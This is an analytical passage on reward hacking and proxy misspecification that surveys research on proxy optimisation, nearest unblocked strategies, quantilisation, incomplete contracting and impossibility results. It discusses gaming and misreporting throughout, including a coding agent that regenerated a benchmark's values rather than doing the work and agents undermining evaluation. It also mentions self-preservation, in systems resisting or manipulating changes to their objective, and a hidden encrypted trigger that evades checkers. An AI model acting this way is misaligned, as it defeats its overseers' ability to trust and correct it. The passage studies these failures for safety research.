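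In the table, the floor at 0 keeps the loss bounded. Under a different budget, the loss can grow without limit as the floor is lowered. Suppose an attribute at level s uses eˢ units of a resource, 4 units are available, and all four attributes start at 0, using one unit each. The total value is then 0, which is the highest possible. Lowering diversity and well-being can free at most 2 units, enough to raise revenue and engagement by 0.69 each. The total value ends at −18.6 if the floor is −10, and at −198.6 if the floor is −100. The proxy, which counts only revenue and engagement, gains about 1.4 in both cases. If diversity is added to the proxy, well-being still falls to its floor, and with a floor of −10 the total is −9.1.

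The paper's explanation for the turning point is a quantity called sensitivity, the value gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the four-attribute case with squares, the sensitivity of attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two, so the designers were right to mention revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, and beyond that point the unmentioned attributes have the higher sensitivities. The proxy became a bad one because the robot had changed the conditions it was designed for.

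### Holding attributes still, or changing the proxy

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is to limit the robot's impact by making it keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. The designers set the proxy equal to the utility function U with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

This prevents the loss but may also prevent the improvement. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the budget is fully used, so a system that must keep diversity and well-being at 7 cannot raise revenue or engagement. It stays at 16 although a state worth 20 is available, so the constraint wrongly excludes all the gains the designers wanted. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where there are spare resources, the same rule lets the system reach 20. The paper also acknowledges that it is difficult in practice to require a robot to leave alone a large set of attributes that nobody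 has listed.

The other remedy is to let a person inspect the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case this is useless, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection, so the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers unmentioned attributes only as much as its proxy gains require.

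If the robot is efficient, the designers should include in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. Theorem 3 guarantees that any increase in this proxy also increases utility, provided the state stays close enough to the present one. If the designers recalculate the sensitivities often and the robot moves slowly enough, they can keep increasing utility this way until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

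The table shows how often the person must inspect the system. If revenue and engagement rise by 1 between inspections, the person can stop the system at (5, 5, 5, 5). If they rise by 3, they reach 4 at the first inspection, when they are still the right attributes to mention, and 7 by the second, when the whole gain has been lost.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. At each step, the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the others fixed. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), one step trades off diversity against revenue until both are 5, which raises the total to 18. Another does the same with well-being and engagement, which raises the total to 20.

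These results depend on people knowing more than they put in the proxy. To choose the right attributes, they have to compare the sensitivities of all L attributes, including those they leave out. That is plausible when the difficulty is communicating a long list of preferences to a machine, but much less so when nobody had thought of the requirement, as with the key-value store that saved nothing. The results also depend on the robot not interfering with people's ability to change its proxy.

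### The nearest unblocked strategy

Designers who see a bad result often add a constraint to prevent it. In the squares example, setting a minimum of 5 for diversity raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.2, although well-being still ends at 0. Adding a minimum for well-being raises the total to 20. Two added constraints are enough because the example has only four attributes and everyone can see them.

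When a constraint rules out an optimiser's highest-scoring option, the optimiser tends to move to the nearest unblocked strategy. This is often very similar to the forbidden option, differing just enough to avoid the wording of the constraint. If designers tell a system to make people happy and then forbid it to give them heroin, its next-best plan may be to give them another drug with much the same effect. People do something comparable when the law bans a profitable scheme and they devise a slightly different one that stays within the letter of the ban.

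The pattern is predictable under three preconditions:

- The system is searching for whatever meets some criterion, so an option similar to the blocked one may score well for the same reason.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbouring options. This is not true of noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves as a substitute.
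- The system lacks a complete definition of what the designers value in that domain. A chess program has one, because the rules define a win, so its programmers do not have to keep forbidding individual bad moves.

A patch may hold for a long time and then fail when the system gains a new ability, because the ability adds options that nobody considered when writing the patch. Testing the patched system before it gains the ability will not reveal those options. This is a reason to prefer allow-lists to block-lists that designers keep extending, even though allow-lists also exclude some acceptable strategies.

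### Making bad routes expensive

Adding a constraint may make disaster less likely even if a loophole remains, because the remaining bad routes may be harder. The constraint doesn't have to make them impossible, only harder than the good route or too difficult for the system. In discussions of this problem, someone often proposes a goal for a very capable AI system, someone else finds a loophole that leads to disaster, and they repeat this with more and more constraints until the first person gives up, even though finding another loophole doesn't show that disaster is as likely as before.

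A goal such as "build at most one million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any death" combines several constraints. The time limit rules out a plan to gather strength in secret for decades, and the condition against causing death probably rules out releasing self-replicating machines. Some plans may meet every condition and still end in disaster, but they would be much harder to carry out than running a paperclip factory.

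The cap on the number of paperclips is much of the reason the system chooses a good route over a bad one. Suppose the good route scores 100 with a penalty of 10, and the bad route scores 1,000 with a penalty of 50. Raising the bad route's penalty tenfold, to 500, is not enough, because its net score is still 500 against 90. If the score stops rising at 100, the bad route nets only 50 with its original penalty, so the system chooses the good one.

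A cap also removes a premise of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, that the proxy always rises with the attributes it includes. If the recommendation system's proxy stops rising at 10, the system scores the same at (5, 5, 5, 5) and (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), so it could stop at the first or go on to the second. The designers therefore depend on further action having some drawback that breaks the tie. They also have to choose the cap well, since a cap of 14 would again lead to a total of 16.

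This reply is fairly convincing for elaborate catastrophes, which need many difficult steps that constraints can obstruct. It is weaker for ordinary failures, where the bad route is often a shortcut. The coding agent regenerated the benchmark's values because that was easier than building a store six times as fast. Tight limits on time and scale also rule out long-term planning, which is what some designers want a capable system for. And difficult steps become easier as a system becomes more capable, so a constraint that is sufficient for one system may not be for its successor.

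### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

A proxy can go wrong even without competition for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward at all. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

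J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π′ to π raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no sequence of improvements in the proxy can ever make things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot's only choice for each room is whether to clean it. Getting the weights slightly wrong can also be harmless. Rewarding all rooms equally is unhackable when the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

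The attic-and-bedroom proxy becomes hackable if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 on the proxy. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.9, though it is worth 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small variations of it, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, ranking all the policies equal. The theorem still applies if the designers consider only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy.

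A policy's visit counts record how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. These counts are the coordinates of a point in space, and a reward function ranks points by how far they lie in one direction. If two reward functions point in different directions and there is room to move every way from the current point, some small step will increase one reward and reduce the other.

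The prospects are better when the set of policies is finite, because a designer can rotate the reward direction until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so two policies with different visit counts cannot tie unless all the policies do. The paper describes the omission as minor, and the condition is easy to meet. However, the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and finding it requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies.

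The same paper extends the impossibility result to errors about how the world works. If an agent plans with an imperfect model of its environment, then on any set of policies that contains an open set, the model will rank some pair in the wrong order (again with trivial exceptions). The paper also limits how large these reversals can be. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, transition probabilities off by at most 0.001 and an effective horizon of 10 steps, the model cannot favour one policy by more than 0.09 when the other is actually better by more than 0.09, out of a possible total reward of 10. At 100 steps, the bound is 9 out of 100. The bound grows a hundredfold when the horizon grows tenfold, which is a good reason to distrust long plans made in a simulator.

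Hackability is a weak warning, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge when they call their definition conservative. The definition does not distinguish a disaster from a trivial reversal in the ranking of two policies that nobody would use. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a definition closer to what designers worry about. They start from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and count the proxy as hackable only if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. By this definition, the four-attribute proxy is hackable if the system runs to the end, because the true reward is then 14.1, compared with 16 under the reference policy. It would not be hackable if the floor on the unmentioned attributes were 2.

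The looser definition also makes it possible to repair a proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy with feedback and proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, optimising the repaired proxy does no worse than the reference policy. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's inspections, this method works because it lets the proxy change.

### Effort that nobody evaluates

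An AI system trained on human preferences may care, in effect, about some things its evaluators do not check. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this and still derive a distortion. They adapt an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom from 1991, in which workers move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy. Their argument has five axioms:

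1. The quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, at least two.
2. The evaluation captures only K of them, fewer than N.
3. The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. Quality dimensions multiply as tools interact: with T tools there are at least T + αT(T−1)/2, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact.

The first result uses axioms 1 to 4 and the assumption that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. An evaluated dimension gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one gets (1 − λ)w, where w is the dimension's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the evaluation's influence on the agent. Unevaluated dimensions lose the most weight, so they never receive more than the ideal effort and usually receive less.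 The total value is always below the best achievable.

Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is evaluated, quality is the square root of effort, and r equals w. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. When λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension, and the total value is 5% below the best possible. When λ is 0.9, it puts in 99%, and the loss is 23%. As λ approaches 1, effort on the unevaluated dimension falls to zero, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. For smaller values, the agent's remaining concern for that dimension keeps the effort above zero. Wang and Huang call the outcome an equilibrium because the agent is doing the best it can under its weights, so fixing one symptom does not remove the cause.

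Wang and Huang's claim that distortion is inevitable goes further than their proof. They assume that some dimensions have no influence at all on the evaluation, which does not follow from the evaluation being low-dimensional. A single score could in principle respond to all N dimensions in the right proportions, and an agent maximising it would then divide its effort perfectly. They answer a similar objection by arguing that one number can control behaviour in only one direction, but the right direction would be enough. Distortion is likely because nobody knows how to construct such a score for a complicated task.

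The second result, from Axiom 5, is that the share of dimensions evaluators cover falls towards zero if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools. If every pair of tools interacts and evaluators can cover five dimensions per tool, they cover 91% of the 55 dimensions for an agent with 10 tools, but only 10% of the 5,050 for an agent with 100. Wang and Huang infer that the distortion must grow as well. This seems likely but does not follow from their first result, which shows that there is a loss but not that it increases with the uncovered share. Many of the interactions between tools might hardly matter. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to undermine the evaluation itself.

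### When attributes do not compete

Both economic models depend on scarcity. If diversity and well-being had their own budget of 50, separate from the budget for revenue and engagement, then a system starting from (1, 1, 5, 5) would raise revenue and engagement to 5 each and gain nothing by changing the other two. If working on one attribute also improves another, omitting the second may even be harmless. Wang and Huang note that careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so evaluating either quality partly protects the other. The distortion they describe remains as long as some unevaluated dimension is imperfectly correlated with all the evaluated ones.

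Severe failures can also occur when the proxy leaves nothing out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give an example with three states: a waiting state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. At each step, an agent that tries to leave the waiting state has a small chance, say 1 in 100, of reaching the stepping stone. There it can stay or go on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

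Now suppose the proxy includes every state but has the wrong value for one. It values the stepping stone at +1 instead of −1, perhaps because people are pleased to see the agent get there. Under the proxy, staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, whereas the full cycle earns 0.21. The policy that maximises the proxy reward therefore stays on the stepping stone for ever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

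Marklund and colleagues argue that such errors are common because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen later. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. The researchers prove that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can confuse wanting something for itself with wanting what it leads to, and that this can produce the failure in their example. The agent's time is still scarce, but adding more attributes to the proxy would not help.

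### Searching less hard

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems describe where optimisation leads if it continues indefinitely, but the recommendation system does well if it stops at the right moment. Designers seldom know when that is, but they can limit how hard a system searches. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposed one way to do this, called quantilisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system designed only to make money on the stock market. It might cause a crash because its goal doesn't include avoiding one.

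A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, which gives each option a probability, such as how often a competent person would choose it. It keeps the best-scoring fraction q of that distribution and picks from it at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed form in which an option with base probability P(x) has probability P(x)/q if it scores above the cut-off and zero if it scores below, while options exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

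If the 650 admitted plans from the earlier example are equally likely and q = 0.1, the system draws from the top 65. If all 10 bad plans are among them, the chance of a bad pick is 10/65, or about 15%, compared with 100% for a maximiser whose top-ranked plan is bad. This is the worst case for that value of q, because no plan's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1/q. For the same reason, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution, wherever the bad plans are in the ranking, whereas a maximiser has no such limit.

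A 15% chance of a bad plan is far too high if the plan is disastrous. Even if only one of the ten bad plans would wipe the customer records, the chance of picking it is 1 in 65 per draw, and the chance of picking it at least once in 45 independent draws is about even. Choosing q = 0.5 lowers the chance of a bad pick to 3%, but it lowers performance too. If the plans' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the average score is about 95 for the top tenth and 75 for the top half.

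The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is safe without inspecting any apples, but the paper raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Human behaviour is one candidate for the base distribution. It makes strange and extreme actions improbable, but it contains few examples of tasks people cannot do, and a quantiliser cannot choose an option with zero probability in the base distribution.

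*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects methods that make a system optimise less strongly to offer little benefit relative to their drawbacks, because they restrict its planning on every task, including harmless ones. Training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon can have smaller drawbacks, and it gives an agent no incentive to set up an elaborate exploit that is rewarded only later. The paper cites work by Farquhar and colleagues in which this approach, combined with approval of the agent's actions, avoided multi-step reward hacking in language-model agents. The short horizon doesn't remove the incentive for a shortcut that is rewarded within a single step, so preventing one depends on the approval.

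## Why can designers not write down all the missing constraints?

Quantilisers and short horizons limit the damage an omitted constraint can do, but they don't supply the constraint. Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their findings to AI. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world.

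Real contracts fall short of this even when they look complete. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Taken literally, the agreement makes the buyer pay for rotten peas, and it puts the farmer in breach if a hurricane destroys the crop. The parties intended neither, so the contract is too loose in the first case and too strict in the second.

### Five causes of omission

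People can't think of everything, which economists call bounded rationality. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that learns to move boxes across an empty room. After deployment, a vase of water stands in the robot's learned path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. With more effort, the designers would have anticipated the vase, but nobody can tell when a list of such things is complete.

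Drafters also leave out constraints they have thought of, because each clause takes time to write. Suppose a clause would take $2,000 of an engineer's time and cover a situation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising. If that situation would cost $100,000, leaving the clause out costs $100 on average, so a sensible drafter omits it. The same calculation can be badly wrong for an AI system, because an optimiser that scores well in the omitted situation will steer towards it, making it more likely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how large the loss can then become.

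Designers may know that a quality matters but have no practical way to verify it. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they have no good measure of whether it makes room for other drivers. In such cases, economists recommend weakening the rewards for what can be measured, so the best contract may leave out a term that the parties could easily have written. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because teachers paid by scores spend less time on creative problem-solving. Similarly, a garage that pays its mechanics per repair gives them a reason to recommend unnecessary repairs.

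Omission can also be strategic. A seller who knows that a machine tends to fail in its third year does not want to propose a clause covering such failures. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find the parallel with AI less obvious, since designers don't bargain with a machine over its reward. Their nearest example is a training method in which designers withhold information about whether a network's data came from a simulator or the real world, so that the network learns features that work in both. More speculatively, a capable system that expected people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to keep its current one.

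The remaining cause is disagreement over what is acceptable, which is missing from their table of causes but appears in their discussion of welfare economics. Individuals' preferences alone don't determine a coherent measure of social welfare, so someone has to make a collective judgement, and the result will be misaligned with some people's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the term "human values" is notoriously imprecise.

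The share of a system's possible behaviours that everyone accepts depends on how much people's objections overlap. If ten groups all object to the same tenth of the behaviours, 90% are acceptable to everyone. If each group objects to a tenth and the objections are statistically independent, about 35% are acceptable to everyone, and if each group objects to a different tenth, none are.

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi studies how much effort it takes to reach agreement. In the model, N agents, some of them human, must approximately agree on M objectives with high probability, so small errors and occasional failures are allowed. Nayebi proves that once M or N is large enough, agreement requires a substantial overhead that no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid. The result is a bound on effort, and designers can reduce that effort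 by choosing fewer objectives or consulting fewer people, but the people they leave out may then find the result unacceptable.

### What fills the gaps in human contracts

Suppose an employer hires a person to carry the boxes, pays her per box and never mentions vases. If a vase is in her way, she walks round it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that her contract includes implied terms as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, damage her reputation or feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect her, because she knows nobody will expect her to finish the job if her employer locks her out.

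When a dispute arises, courts interpret ambiguous wording and fill some of the gaps in a contract, and both parties can predict roughly what a court would decide. An AI system has no wages or reputation for a court to take away. A court can make the company that runs the system pay, which gives the company a reason to fix it, but the penalty affects the system only through the changes the company makes.

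In everyday cases, norms supply most of the constraints that designers leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing these norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The right treatment of the vase changes if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients and the only quick route goes through the vase. It changes again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need systems that can consult norms from outside their own reward function, as the worker does.

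The box-moving robot of 2018 had no access to norms. Today's language models have learned enough from text to usually be able to describe what a considerate worker would do around a vase, so ignorance is a smaller part of the problem now. But knowing a norm does not guarantee that a model will act on it. The agents that broke their written guardrails when no one was attacking them had those guardrails in their instructions. Training can make a model more inclined to follow norms, but the norms remain stated constraints.

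Renegotiation is the one way of filling gaps that may work better for designers than for employers. Designers can normally rewrite an AI system's objective without its consent, whereas an employee can demand payment before accepting new terms, a problem economists call hold-up. Designers would lose this advantage if a system became able to resist, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that earlier researchers were not optimistic about building powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate such changes. A system may have less reason to resist if it is uncertain about its objective and treats human corrections as evidence about it.

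### Twenty yes-or-no features

The number of situations is a problem even for a designer who knows every relevant feature. Suppose a situation is completely described by twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether a file belongs to a customer, whether a backup exists and whether the user has confirmed the action. These features allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different situations. A rule that uses only some of the features treats situations alike if they differ only in the others.

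| Features the rule uses | Classes | Situations in each class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Suppose the designers would accept an action in 30,000 of the 32,768 situations in one class of the five-feature rule. The rule must either allow the action throughout the class, which wrongly admits 2,768 cases, or forbid it throughout, which wrongly excludes 30,000. Rewording the rule can't improve on these two options as long as it uses the same five features.

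Adding a sixth feature may help a lot or not at all. If the bad cases are exactly those without a backup, a rule that checks for a backup removes every error in the class. If the sixth feature is irrelevant, it splits the class into two halves, each with 15,000 acceptable cases and 1,384 unacceptable ones, and the total number of errors stays the same.

Twenty features are still manageable. A person judging one situation per second for eight hours a day would cover every situation in just over 36 days, and a computer could apply a finished test to all of them almost instantly. But each new feature doubles the number of situations. With 30 features the same person would need about 102 years, and with 40 more than 100,000 years.

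These figures assume that the designers judge every situation separately, which is often unnecessary. If deleting customer records is never acceptable, a rule that checks only for deletion correctly covers the half of all situations where it occurs, whatever the other nineteen features are. At the other extreme, an action might be acceptable only when an even number of the twenty features are present. Any rule that ignored even one feature would then be wrong in half of all situations. Real standards lie between these extremes, with some short prohibitions that hold nearly everywhere and many judgements that depend on combinations of features.

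### Why general rules cover too much and too little

Legal philosophers reached similar conclusions without counting. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general language "open texture". A word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and the fringe never disappears completely.

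Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't settle the doubtful cases in advance. They don't know which combinations of facts will occur, and their own aims are partly undecided. Until somebody brings the toy car to the park, they have not chosen between quiet there and the pleasure of children who use such toys. The second reason is more troubling for designers, because the acceptable region may have no definite boundary to write down until a case gives them occasion to decide where it lies.

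The readings of unclear words also multiply, so a set of instructions containing twenty words with two readings each has 1,048,576 combined readings. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2026) considers an AI system that has to check its own understanding of such instructions, where the readings must jointly satisfy a set of constraints. The paper proves that this check is as hard as a standard logic problem with no known efficient general method.

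Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule is a generalisation that fits its purpose imperfectly, even when its meaning is clear. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to keep its customers from being disturbed. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a quiet, well-trained dog, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a shouting guest. Over-inclusion corresponds to wrongly excluded behaviour and under-inclusion to wrongly admitted behaviour.

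The restaurant could let its waiters admit any dog that would not disturb people. Schauer argues that the ban itself would then not constrain the waiters, because they would be applying its purpose directly. A rule constrains people only if they follow it in some cases where it serves its purpose badly. They may have good reason to do so, since rules make behaviour predictable and limit the damage from poor judgement. A permission check is a strict rule of this kind, because it can't make an exception for a harmless request unless somebody has programmed one.

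Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and standards as a matter of timing and cost. Officials settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone drives, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", afterwards. Rules generally cost more to write and less to apply. If a rule costs $50,000 to write and $1 per case to apply, and a standard costs $1,000 to write and $20 per case to apply, the rule becomes cheaper after about 2,580 cases.

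On this basis, rules are worth writing when the same kind of case recurs often. A general-purpose AI agent can take millions of actions and still keep meeting new kinds of case, so the number of actions alone does not justify rules. Kaplow also argued that rules are not inherently less accurate than standards. People who hold the common opposite view usually compare a simple rule with a subtle standard, but a rule can be as detailed as its authors are willing to make it. In the twenty-feature example, a rule that uses every feature can be perfectly accurate. Rules are inaccurate when they leave out detail, which their authors do because writing it all down takes a lot of work.

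Writing down every missing constraint might take a very large number of rules. LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, consider neural networks, which handle many tasks that people can do but can't explain. Many such networks are equivalent to a collection of simple linear rules, each valid for some range of inputs, and the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of layers. LaCroix and Bengio infer that broad principles, applied by people with judgement, will capture moral behaviour better than explicit rules. Their mathematics shows that translating a network exactly may take an enormous number of rules, but a much shorter list might still be a good approximation.

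A small error at the edge of a rule can matter a lot because an optimiser tends to settle there. If the objective and all the constraints are linear, and the score has a maximum, some best solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where a badly drawn boundary does most harm. (With more complicated objectives, the best solution may lie in the interior.) LaCroix and Bengio see the same pattern in companies, whose lobbying against particular laws suggests that those laws limit their profits.

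### Does the safe set have measure zero?

Some researchers go further and claim to prove that complete specification, or safety itself, is impossible. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) starts from an argument he calls the Enumeration Paradox. Designers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour, but teaching a system to be safe requires comprehensive examples, which they couldn't produce without that list.

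The last step is doubtful, because people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule they are using, just as they can recognise a friend's face but not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick it out. They can therefore supply examples without having the list. Whether they can supply enough of the right examples is a harder question, but a practical rather than a logical one.

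Yao then offers several mathematical arguments. One is that safe policies have measure zero among all the possible settings of a standard type of neural network. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square has zero area, so a point chosen at random in the square will almost certainly miss it. If safe policies were like that line, random search would almost certainly miss them, and Yao argues that ordinary training would too.

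A small example shows that the claim can't hold in general. A network has one unit, which outputs the larger of 0 and wx + b, where the input x lies between −1 and 1, and any output above 1 is harmful. The network is safe for every input whenever |w| + b ≤ 1. If w and b can each take any value from −1 to 1, 75% of the settings are safe. The boundary between the safe and unsafe settings, the bent line where |w| + b = 1, does have zero area. Yao's outline of the proof relies on a small change being able to push a policy across such a boundary, which is true only of policies near the boundary.

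Another reason in his summary is that a safety rule can depend on context the model can't observe. Suppose an assistant should give a drug dosage to nurses but not to anyone else, and can't tell who is asking. It then has to treat everyone alike, so no policy is right for both groups. This is a real limit, but the designers could supply the missing information or have the assistant always refuse, which is safe but wrongly excludes the nurses.

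The claim also fails if small errors are tolerated, as Yao's own evidence shows. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 0.01. He presents this as support for the theorem, but if acceptable policies had measure zero, a random sample should contain none. At the rate he found, 1,000 random draws would have about a 98% chance of including at least one acceptable policy.

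Yao also argues by counting possible behaviours. A system that gives a yes-or-no answer in each of the 1,048,576 situations has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible patterns of answers, and Yao supposes that only one is safe. Tolerating errors in up to 1% of situations helps very little here, because the accepted patterns still make up only about 1 in 2 to the power of 960,000.

But designers don't choose patterns at random. Adding two ten-digit binary numbers also takes twenty yes-or-no inputs, and the correct procedure is one among even more possible patterns, yet a basic calculator carries it out perfectly. A behaviour with a simple structure can be easy to specify even if it is extremely rare among the possibilities. The count therefore shows only that finding a safe policy takes information about what makes it safe, not that one is hard to find.

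Yao's best reply is that a 1% tolerance is far too generous, because society will demand at most one failure in a billion decisions from high-impact systems. Even at that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions per second would fail about every 11.6 days. This argument treats every failure as a catastrophe, which most are not, but with a 1% error rate the same system would fail ten times every second. The random sample does not measure how common policies with a one-in-a-billion error rate are.

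### Does worst-case hardness bind in practice?

Yao also proves that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. One bad situation shows that a policy is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every bad situation, and every known method for doing this takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is always true, so a fast safety checker would also solve the hard problem of deciding whether a formula is always true.

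Yao extends the theorem to policies that may make some errors, but only if the permitted error rate is smaller than the smallest possible non-zero rate. With twenty features, one bad situation is an error rate of about one in a million, so a permitted rate below that allows no errors at all. A designer who can accept a larger error rate may use random tests, within their statistical limits.

Yao defends worst-case analysis on the grounds that capable systems seek out the rare situations in which their constraints fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst situation for a given policy, but the hardness theorem is about the worst policy for a given checker. It shows that some policies are hard to check, and designers don't have to use those policies. Chip engineers rely on automated provers for related logic problems that are equally hard in the worst case, partly because they can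 lay out their designs to keep the proofs manageable.

The checking layer described earlier, which examines requests instead of programs, applies the same idea. Yao accepts that verification has shown promise on specific, bounded problems, and the first of his three ways forward is to limit systems to what people can verify. This limit is likely to wrongly exclude some behaviour, since a system simple enough to check may be unable to do much of what its designers want.

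Computational hardness does limit what a checker can find when somebody has built a policy to defeat inspection. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger that a checker could find only by breaking the encryption protecting it. Hardness may also limit what a checker can find in a large network that nobody designed to be checkable.

### The semantic-gap result

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) discusses another impossibility claim, from B. Szasz's 2026 paper *Specification Incompleteness and the Limits of Reward-Based Alignment*. As Spizzirri reports it, Szasz argues that no procedure can decide in every case whether behaviour on an open-ended task achieves what somebody intended. The argument reduces this question to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Szasz adds a semantic-gap result, that no finite formal description of prohibited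 behaviour can match the intent behind a task that "outruns" finite description, and concludes that a sufficiently capable optimiser will always find the gap between the description and the intent.

Undecidability rules out a constraint that fits perfectly, but it doesn't rule out one that errs only by excluding acceptable cases. In the halting problem, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. But a computer can decide whether a program stops within ten seconds by running it for ten seconds. A constraint that allows only programs that stop in that time never admits one that runs forever, though it wrongly excludes one that would have stopped after eleven seconds.

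The semantic-gap result applies to fewer tasks than its conclusion suggests. If a task's intent goes beyond every finite description, it follows almost immediately that no finite description matches it, so the important question is which real tasks are like that. A set can also have a short definition without being decidable. "Programs that stop" defines a set exactly in three words, even though no procedure can determine for every program whether it belongs to the set.

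Written constraints can differ from what the designers intended without leading an optimiser to a harmful outcome. The only error may be that they forbid some acceptable outcomes. If they do allow an unacceptable one, that matters only when the objective favours it.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a related argument about filters that should let acceptable prompts through and block undesirable ones. The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth. A filter that must classify every prompt correctly faces limits of this kind. The task is easier if the filter may also reject prompts it can't classify, but some users will then have harmless prompts rejected.

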